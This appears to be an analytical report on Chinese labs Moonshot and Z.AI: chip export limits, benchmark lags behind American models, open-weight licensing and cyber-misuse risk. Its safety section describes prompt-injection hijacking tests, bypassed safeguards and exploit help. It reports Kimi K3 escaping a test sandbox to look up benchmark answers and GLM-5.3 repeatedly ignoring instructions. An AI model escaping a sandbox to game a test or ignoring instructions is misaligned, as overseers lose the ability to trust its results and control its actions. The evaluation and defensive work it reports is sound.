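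A cluster of 750 H100s could have pretrained K2 in about four months. K3 uses more than three times as much computation per token as K2, so the same cluster would have needed about a year to pretrain it, even on the same amount of text. If the 8,000 chips that Moonshot wanted in Europe were B200s, they would have amounted to about 24 times the limit.

The rule should hurt serving models less than training them. Moonshot could run copies of K3 on a few hundred rented chips in each of many unconnected data centers, as long as each center's total for Chinese companies stayed below the limit. A big training run needs closely linked chips, and the rule counts the capacity of linked data centers together.

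Exporters also need a license for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Data centers that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS made claims about whether past rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. They could matter to Moonshot if the investigation of its chips goes ahead.

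Moonshot dropped its $150 million Indonesian deal the same week the US announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-October price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, $150 million would have rented about 2,200 chips for a year, though large customers usually get a discount. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. By November 24 the hourly rental price had fallen 7%, and Asian data centers were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

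### Later models

In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, people familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely. K2, K2.5 and K3 came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally be due around January 2027. The sources now think it could come in mid-2027, and say that computing power inside China can't fill the gap.

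That forecast is the worst case, since the rule allows licenses and smaller rentals. 陳 reports that Moonshot has already rented more capacity in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips.

Z.AI has also delayed GLM-5.5, its flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, which it had planned to release in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one of the sources said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only days old, so it can't fully explain the original delay, which the same source blamed partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's better defenses against distillation.

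### How the shortage affects customers

Moonshot had to stop selling new subscriptions three days after launching K3. Its daily sales had risen at least sixfold by late July, according to one person familiar with the matter, and a company can't increase its supply of chips that much in a few days.

Z.AI has raised its API prices instead. Higher costs probably don't explain the increase, since the company says its cost per token has fallen. Better models let Z.AI charge more, but demand also exceeded supply, and high prices helped ration its limited computing power.

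Moonshot has looked for a way to serve K3 on other companies' chips. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model on their cloud platforms, and it wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). At 30%, Moonshot would keep a larger share than Z.AI, which keeps only about 25% of its API revenue after direct costs, and Moonshot wouldn't have to run any servers. Anyone can download K3's weights, so the American companies would presumably be paying for a commercial license or for help running the model.

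The talks were also awkward for the US government, because American companies would be bringing customers and income to Moonshot using the kind of chips the government was trying to keep from the company.

### Does scarcity help or hurt?

Many people in the industry think the shortage made Chinese developers more inventive. There is some evidence for this at both companies. Moonshot's researchers developed a form of Attention Residuals that uses less computing power because the company didn't have enough for the full version. Tang told investors in August that with limited computing power, blindly adding parameters brings limited returns. GLM-5.3 therefore has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI spent a month improving it with more reinforcement learning on long tasks.

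But developers can do this kind of work without a shortage. Mixture of experts and Muon, which both save computation, started in the United States. Chinese developers also publish most of their improvements, so an American company can use the same methods on five times as many chips.

Laila Khawaja of Gavekal thinks American companies' greater spending on exploratory research could produce the next big advance. One argument for this is that most new ideas fail, so a company that can test more of them is more likely to find one that works. Some ideas also work in a small model but stop working in a large one, as Moonshot found when it scaled up Muon. A company that can afford only one large run therefore has good reason to choose a design that somebody has already tested, as Moonshot did with K2. The savings from this caution are easier to see than any advances Moonshot and Z.AI missed, because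 nobody can count the ideas they never tried.

A shortage of computing power seems most useful when a company knows roughly what it wants to build and has to find a more efficient way to build it. It is more harmful when nobody knows what will work. Even for known methods, efficient designs have not removed the need for chips. Moonshot has some of the most efficient designs in the field, but if Reuters' sources are right, it expects its next model to take twice as long without foreign computing power.

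## How close are they to Anthropic and OpenAI?

On one broad index, the best Kimi model was about two months behind the best American models when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. Harder tests show a wider gap, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is well behind Kimi.

### How to calculate a lag

To work out a lag, take the Chinese model's score on some test and find the first day when a publicly available American model scored at least as high. The lag is the time since then:

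$$L(t) = t - \min\{\,d : U(d) \ge s\,\}$$

Here *s* is the Chinese model's score, U(d) is the best American score on day *d*, and *t* is the day of the comparison.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used this method with the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to put old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first proprietary model to reach that score, on September 1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better Chinese model had come out. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that day with 368.

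A small difference in score can mean a large difference in lag. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored 323, 14 points less than K3.1 Pro. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached that level in June, so on December 3 Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. The lag also depends on the date used, since K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind on October 23, when Moonshot was already selling access to it.

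Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, so Moonshot narrowed the gap somewhat over the summer. Open-weight models had been almost this close before, though. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, at 71 days behind.

Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. That average predates K3. According to the commentary *On Kimi K3*, a preliminary, unofficial score put K3 exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. If that's right, K3 maintained the pace of Chinese progress but didn't speed it up.

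### The newest Kimi and GLM models

Artificial Analysis ranks current models on a separate Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 27, has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. For the first time, most of the index (60%) comes from tests with private questions or hidden answers. Artificial Analysis published these scores:

| Model | Developer | Score |
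|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | 32 |

The American companies soon moved further ahead. By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second with a score of 62, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GLM-5.4 came out too late to be on either list.

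Kimi did much better on the previous version of the index. Willison (2026) noted on October 23, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on it, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three behind Opus 5.5. Four days later, on the new version, the same model was 11 points behind Astra and 12 behind Opus.

Four tests account for nearly all of the gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5. Multiplying the difference in each score by the test's weight gives its share of the 12 points:

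| Test | Weight | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 15% | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (difficult exam questions) | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 points |

K3.1 Pro's poor score on FrontierCode is surprising because the model came first in the other coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. FrontierCode has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, and a solution counts only if a project's maintainer would accept it. 杨 explains in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that working code can still fail if it changes too much, ignores the project's style or risks breaking something else. Kimi seems better at getting a program to work than at writing code that other programmers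 would want to keep. Gemini 4 Argon did hardly any better on FrontierCode, with 25.7%.

SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark is harder still, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so no Chinese model on the list scored higher than that. These scores may understate the American lead, because safety filters blocked some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's attempts in biology and cybersecurity.

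Agent Arena ranks models by whether real users confirm that a job is done, complain or have to correct the model, instead of using set tasks. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models and 13th overall in early November, based on more than 17,500 sessions. So all 12 entries ahead of it were proprietary.

### American and British government tests

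The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release. To combine easy and hard tests, CAISI assumes that each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points make the odds of success ten times as high, so a model 400 points better would solve that same task about 91% of the time.

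CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI thought it was probably the best open-weight model at the time. Its results on individual tests varied widely:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
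| OTIS AIME (high-school mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | Public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

The mathematics test is now too easy to separate the models. GLM-5.2 was far behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language. But it was also far behind on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Secret questions therefore don't fully explain the gap, which also seems to widen when the work is difficult and takes many steps.

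Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in cybersecurity. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, according to Import AI (2026). On a longer simulated attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, but only in cybersecurity. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to their preliminary results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in about half of the 41 cases.

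K3 also had to break into a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In an earlier round of AISI tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten and GPT-5.5 in three. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how well the models would do against a company watching for intruders.

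### What Moonshot and Z.AI say

When Moonshot launched K3 in July, the company ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis's index had the same order at the time, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 beat both American models in front-end coding on Arena, a ranking site, and tied with Sol in general text.

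K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work. Artificial Analysis found that K3 met 51% of the graders' requirements, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and about 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's claim was therefore accurate for general ability and office work, but not for cybersecurity.

But K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per Briefcase task, and it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told MarketWatch that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was still better and cheaper (*Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*).

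Moonshot's later figures have held up too. 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) pointed out that Moonshot reported a Terminal-Bench 4.0 score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, slightly below the 67% that Artificial Analysis measured. A company can still give a flattering picture with accurate scores if it publishes mainly the tests on which it does well.

Z.AI's claims are harder to accept. The company placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.AI also claimed in August that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, but the evidence for this is thin.

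Two outside tests show that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). On October 29, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look.

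Neither result shows that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos 5. GLM-5.2 scored between 21% and 24% on ExploitBench. If GLM-5.3 doubled that, it would score 43% to 48%, below the 57.2% that CAISI measured for the older Mythos Preview. The Japanese institute may have used a different test, so this comparison is rough. Z.AI may be right about some narrower task. ainauten's *China’s Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity*, citing The Verge, reported that even GLM-5.2 could match Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding.

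### Musk's prediction

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 was winning praise in Silicon Valley for agentic work that seemed as good as Opus 4.8's. That month, Tang rejected Elon Musk's prediction that China would not match Anthropic's Fable until the first quarter of 2027.

On the Progress Index, Tang was right. K3.1 Pro's score is higher than Fable 5's, since no American model reached K3.1 Pro's level until Fable 5.1. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, four and a half months after Fable 5 and more than two months before the earliest date that fits Musk's prediction. K3.1 Pro is Yang's model, though. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 probably hadn't caught up with Fable 5, since it was 14 points below K3.1 Pro on the October version of the Intelligence Index.

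Musk's case is stronger in cybersecurity, where K3 was far behind in July and Moonshot then removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training. His case would also be stronger if "Fable" meant the current version. Fable 5.2 is 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, and the chip shortage may delay Moonshot's next major model until mid-2027.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far behind a given model is can differ by months. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind "the frontier". *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, applies the date-matching method to the Intelligence Index and gets much shorter lags.

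| Model | Lag at release | Source | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI | CAISI's own selection |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months | Import AI, from AISI | 70 cybersecurity tests |
| GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI | CAISI's own selection |
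| Kimi K3 | 3.1 months | Raschka | Progress Index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | Raschka | Progress Index |

After K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China "has caught up in frontier AI." Flanders-China put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 but scored lower, so the lag is longer than five weeks.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Public questions and answers can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models for tests they know customers will look at.

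Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because K3 came second on Briefcase, whose tasks are private. The new Intelligence Index also measures different kinds of work. It added a science test and dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which K3.1 Pro ranked third, only 20 points behind Opus 5.5's 1,866.

The gap depends even more on the subject. Judged by Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone, K3.1 Pro had no lag in October, because no American model had scored higher. On scientific research tasks, it scored little more than half as high as GPT-6 Astra. Both Chinese companies have put most of their recent effort into coding and agents, so they look closer to the American companies in coding than in science.

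Price also complicates the comparison. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting, for about $10 a task, but only 35 at its lowest, for about $1. A customer who won't pay for the highest setting may get better results from Kimi. But American companies also sell cheap models. K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored nine points higher. According to Artificial Analysis, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had the best scores at every cost per task in November. Measured by cost per task, Kimi and GLM had lost much of the price advantage they had in the summer, at least on these tests.

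These lags are between models that outsiders can test. As Raschka notes, American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company finishes a model two months before releasing it, a Chinese developer that releases its model immediately is two months further behind than it looks. Moonshot and Z.AI also have unreleased models, but they probably have less in reserve because they have fewer chips for training.

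## Why do they give their models away, and what about misuse?

Moonshot has raised billions of dollars to build its models, yet anyone can download Kimi K3 for free. Z.AI has released most of its leading models the same way since 2025. Both companies have commercial reasons for this, and Tang also argues that it makes AI safer. That argument became harder to make in 2026, as the models got better at hacking.

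### What they release

Moonshot released K3 as a 1.56-terabyte download, along with a technical report and some of its software. It disclosed less about K3.1 Pro, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the launch post gave no details of the architecture, training data or computing power. Both companies keep their training data private, and Z.AI also held back the weights of GLM-5.4 at launch.

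Moonshot's license has become stricter. In 2025 it released K2 under the MIT license, a short standard text that allows almost any use, with one added condition: very large products had to display the model's name. The license that Moonshot AI wrote for K3 treats users differently depending on what they do with it:

| Use of K3 | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inside a company, by its own staff | None |
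| In a product, such as a coding assistant | Must display "Kimi K3" above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Selling direct access to the model | Needs an agreement with Moonshot if the seller's group earns over $20 million a year |

The last condition matters most. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls its threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. This is why Moonshot could ask Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from a model they could download for free.

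A license with such limits isn't open-source in the usual sense. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" instead. Z.AI has set fewer conditions. Popa described GLM-5.2 as free to download and commercialize.

### What they get in return

Many foreign companies don't want to send their code or customer data to a server in Beijing. If they have the weights, they can run the model on their own machines. Even the US government's testing center, CAISI, ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and never connected to Z.AI's. Outsiders can also test a downloaded model for political bias. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI scored how closely several models' answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

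The AI platform Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

Moonshot and Z.AI also benefit from other people's work. Outside programmers adapt serving software to their models, and rivals such as DeepSeek publish ideas that both companies can use. But a company could use those ideas without sharing anything itself, so this benefit depends on enough developers continuing to publish.

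The free download is also good advertising for paid services, since few people have the machines to run K3 themselves. But it's hard to tell how many customers openness brings in. Moonshot had so many new subscribers in July that it stopped accepting more eight days before it released the weights, so those subscribers were paying for a good model they couldn't yet download.

### Competing with your own model

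Another company can host the same model without having paid to develop it. Z.AI keeps about 25 cents of every dollar of API revenue after direct costs, and has to pay for its research out of that. A rival with the same 75 cents in direct costs could charge 80 cents for the same usage and still make a small profit. If Z.AI matched that price, it would have only 5 cents left for research. Large cloud companies may also have lower running costs. According to the website BestHub, the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu have launched cheap coding subscriptions based on open models.

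At a meeting in May 2026, investors asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether he could make much money by giving away secrets. "I'm not worried about competition because the market is big enough," he replied, according to To Vima.

That was a fair answer in 2026, when Moonshot and Z.AI had more customers than they could serve. Other hosts were partly serving customers the two companies would have had to turn away. It will be less convincing if chips become plentiful, because a big market doesn't guarantee the developer a share of it. DeepSeek's own annual recurring revenue in July was only about half of Z.AI's $1 billion.

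Moonshot evidently wanted more protection and wrote it into K3's license two months later. On the day the weights came out, seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Their agreements with Moonshot may have discouraged them from charging less, though K3 is also expensive to run.

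### Tang's case for openness

In a July 2026 memo to employees, which Bloomberg reviewed, Tang wrote that frontier AI should stay open to everyone and not belong to a select few. According to Popa, Tang argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight.

Z.AI made the argument more concrete when it launched GLM-5.3 in August, saying that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need advanced tools too, and that a few closed companies shouldn't decide who gets them. Anthropic had limited its Mythos models to vetted organizations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that these organizations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That shows how useful such a model is for defense, and how much a team without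 access is missing. The US order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June gave people outside the United States another reason to agree with Tang.

The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. A company that hosts its own model can close a hacker's account, watch for suspicious requests and improve its filters. It can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards do well in tests.

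Tang's reasoning works better for ordinary software than for AI models. When many people inspect a program, someone may find a security flaw, and then the developers fix it and users install the new version. People who inspect a model may also find that it helps criminals, but the criminals have no reason to install a safer version. Britain's AISI therefore warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

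One reply to concerns about misuse is that open models trail closed ones. In cybersecurity they lag by several months, which AISI treats as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast organizations fix their systems.

On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's weak results in July.

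That reassurance soon looked dated. In Anthropic's tests, published in September, GLM-5.3 completed a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too risky to release to the public. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits from warnings about open models, just as Z.AI benefits from Tang's argument. But if the numbers are right, defenders had only a few months to prepare before an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview.

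### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its next model, K3.1 Pro, less useful to hackers before releasing it. The model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

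It then compared this version with one trained on everything. In each test, the model got a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The programs included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, and they had their usual defenses switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results:

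| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |

Without the filtering, the score would have risen 57.2 points from K3's. The filtering prevented about a sixth of that rise, or 9.5 points. If the security material had been the main source of the skill, removing it should have lowered the score much more. Some of it may have slipped through the filter, but most of the improvement probably came from general training in programming. To attack a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess what will go wrong, test the guess and try again. Fixing a bug takes the same skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

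Filtering still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse. Refusal training leaves the skill in the weights, whereas a model that never learned a technique has less to misuse, even on someone else's computer. The filtered model also failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% of the time versus 9.5%), which could matter to an attacker who needs several steps in a row to work.

Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit is relative, so it rises whenever American companies release a better model. Under it, Moonshot could publish a very dangerous model as long as a more dangerous one was already for sale. The owner of a closed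 model can also cut off a customer, which Moonshot can't do to someone who has downloaded its weights.

Maier thought the comparison might be the most lasting part of the announcement, because companies rarely publish results with and without such a measure. Other developers could run the same test.

### Z.AI's promises and GLM-5.3

Z.AI made formal safety promises before most Chinese developers. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was the only mainland Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers agreed to publish how they would assess severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits they had set.

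Two years later, Z.AI was still publishing little about the safety of particular models. When CAISI reviewed GLM-5.2, it found that the company had reported no results of its own for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

Z.AI took more precautions with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, it reported how well the model could hack and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

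Judging by the scores, Z.AI's claim to have matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 was about finding flaws, the skill that defenders need most. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

Baptista and Chen list several protections. Z.AI screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. It reserves the most sensitive functions for verified users and has started a program, Open Source Shield, to check selected open-source projects for flaws. Most of these measures protect only Z.AI's own service, because the screening and monitoring happen on its servers. A downloaded copy of the model keeps only the training to refuse, which is in the weights.

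That training seems to have been weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of those techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Two weeks was probably too short to fix much, and it was much shorter than the months Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview restricted.

### Independent safety tests

CAISI published the most detailed outside test of a GLM model's safety in July 2026. It first tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an office assistant, by hiding instructions in some of the simulated emails, calendars and documents it could access. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models tested, but not for as long as the American closed ones.

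The results on misuse were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent it, but it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks, which allowed up to 300 steps each. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request isn't openly malicious.

This is hard to fix, because security professionals also write attacks to test their own systems. A model that refused all such work would be useless for the defense Tang has in mind. Hosted services can address this by checking who the customer is, as Z.AI does for GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions.

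In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how much they would actually help.

Kimi K3 has had less testing. In a joint July evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. According to Constantin, K3 also got out of a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, an incident that drew attention in August. That didn't require anyone to intend harm, so safeguards against malicious users wouldn't have prevented it.

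GLM-5.3 had a similar weakness. The security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. EconoTimes reports that CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among the open models it had tested for hacking, and placed it about four months behind the American frontier.

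### What Beijing may restrict

Chinese officials worry about such models too. After Anthropic introduced Mythos, some of them compared it to a nuclear weapon, according to To Vima.

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Trivium China, in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), thought that Beijing wanted the same kind of control over dangerous models that Washington was acquiring. Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and penalties for leaking them. Tang's memo defending openness became public five days after the Reuters report, while his own company was in talks about restricting access.

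A ban would have drawbacks for China. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out that Beijing promotes its open models as a development tool for poorer countries. A ban would also raise costs for American businesses that depend on these models.

The government's first formal proposal, on October 16, was narrower than the July reports had suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of AI technology for writing malicious code and restrict tools that find software flaws, EconoTimes reports. It would also ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

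Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the released Kimi and GLM models should be unaffected. Access through an API, app or website would also be exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some future releases would need permission. GLM-5.3's successors could be among them, since the list includes finding software flaws.

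The proposal would therefore put more pressure on free downloads than on paid services. Z.AI could still sell GLM to foreigners through its API. Customers who chose a Chinese model because they could run it without sending their data to China would have the most to lose. The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft.
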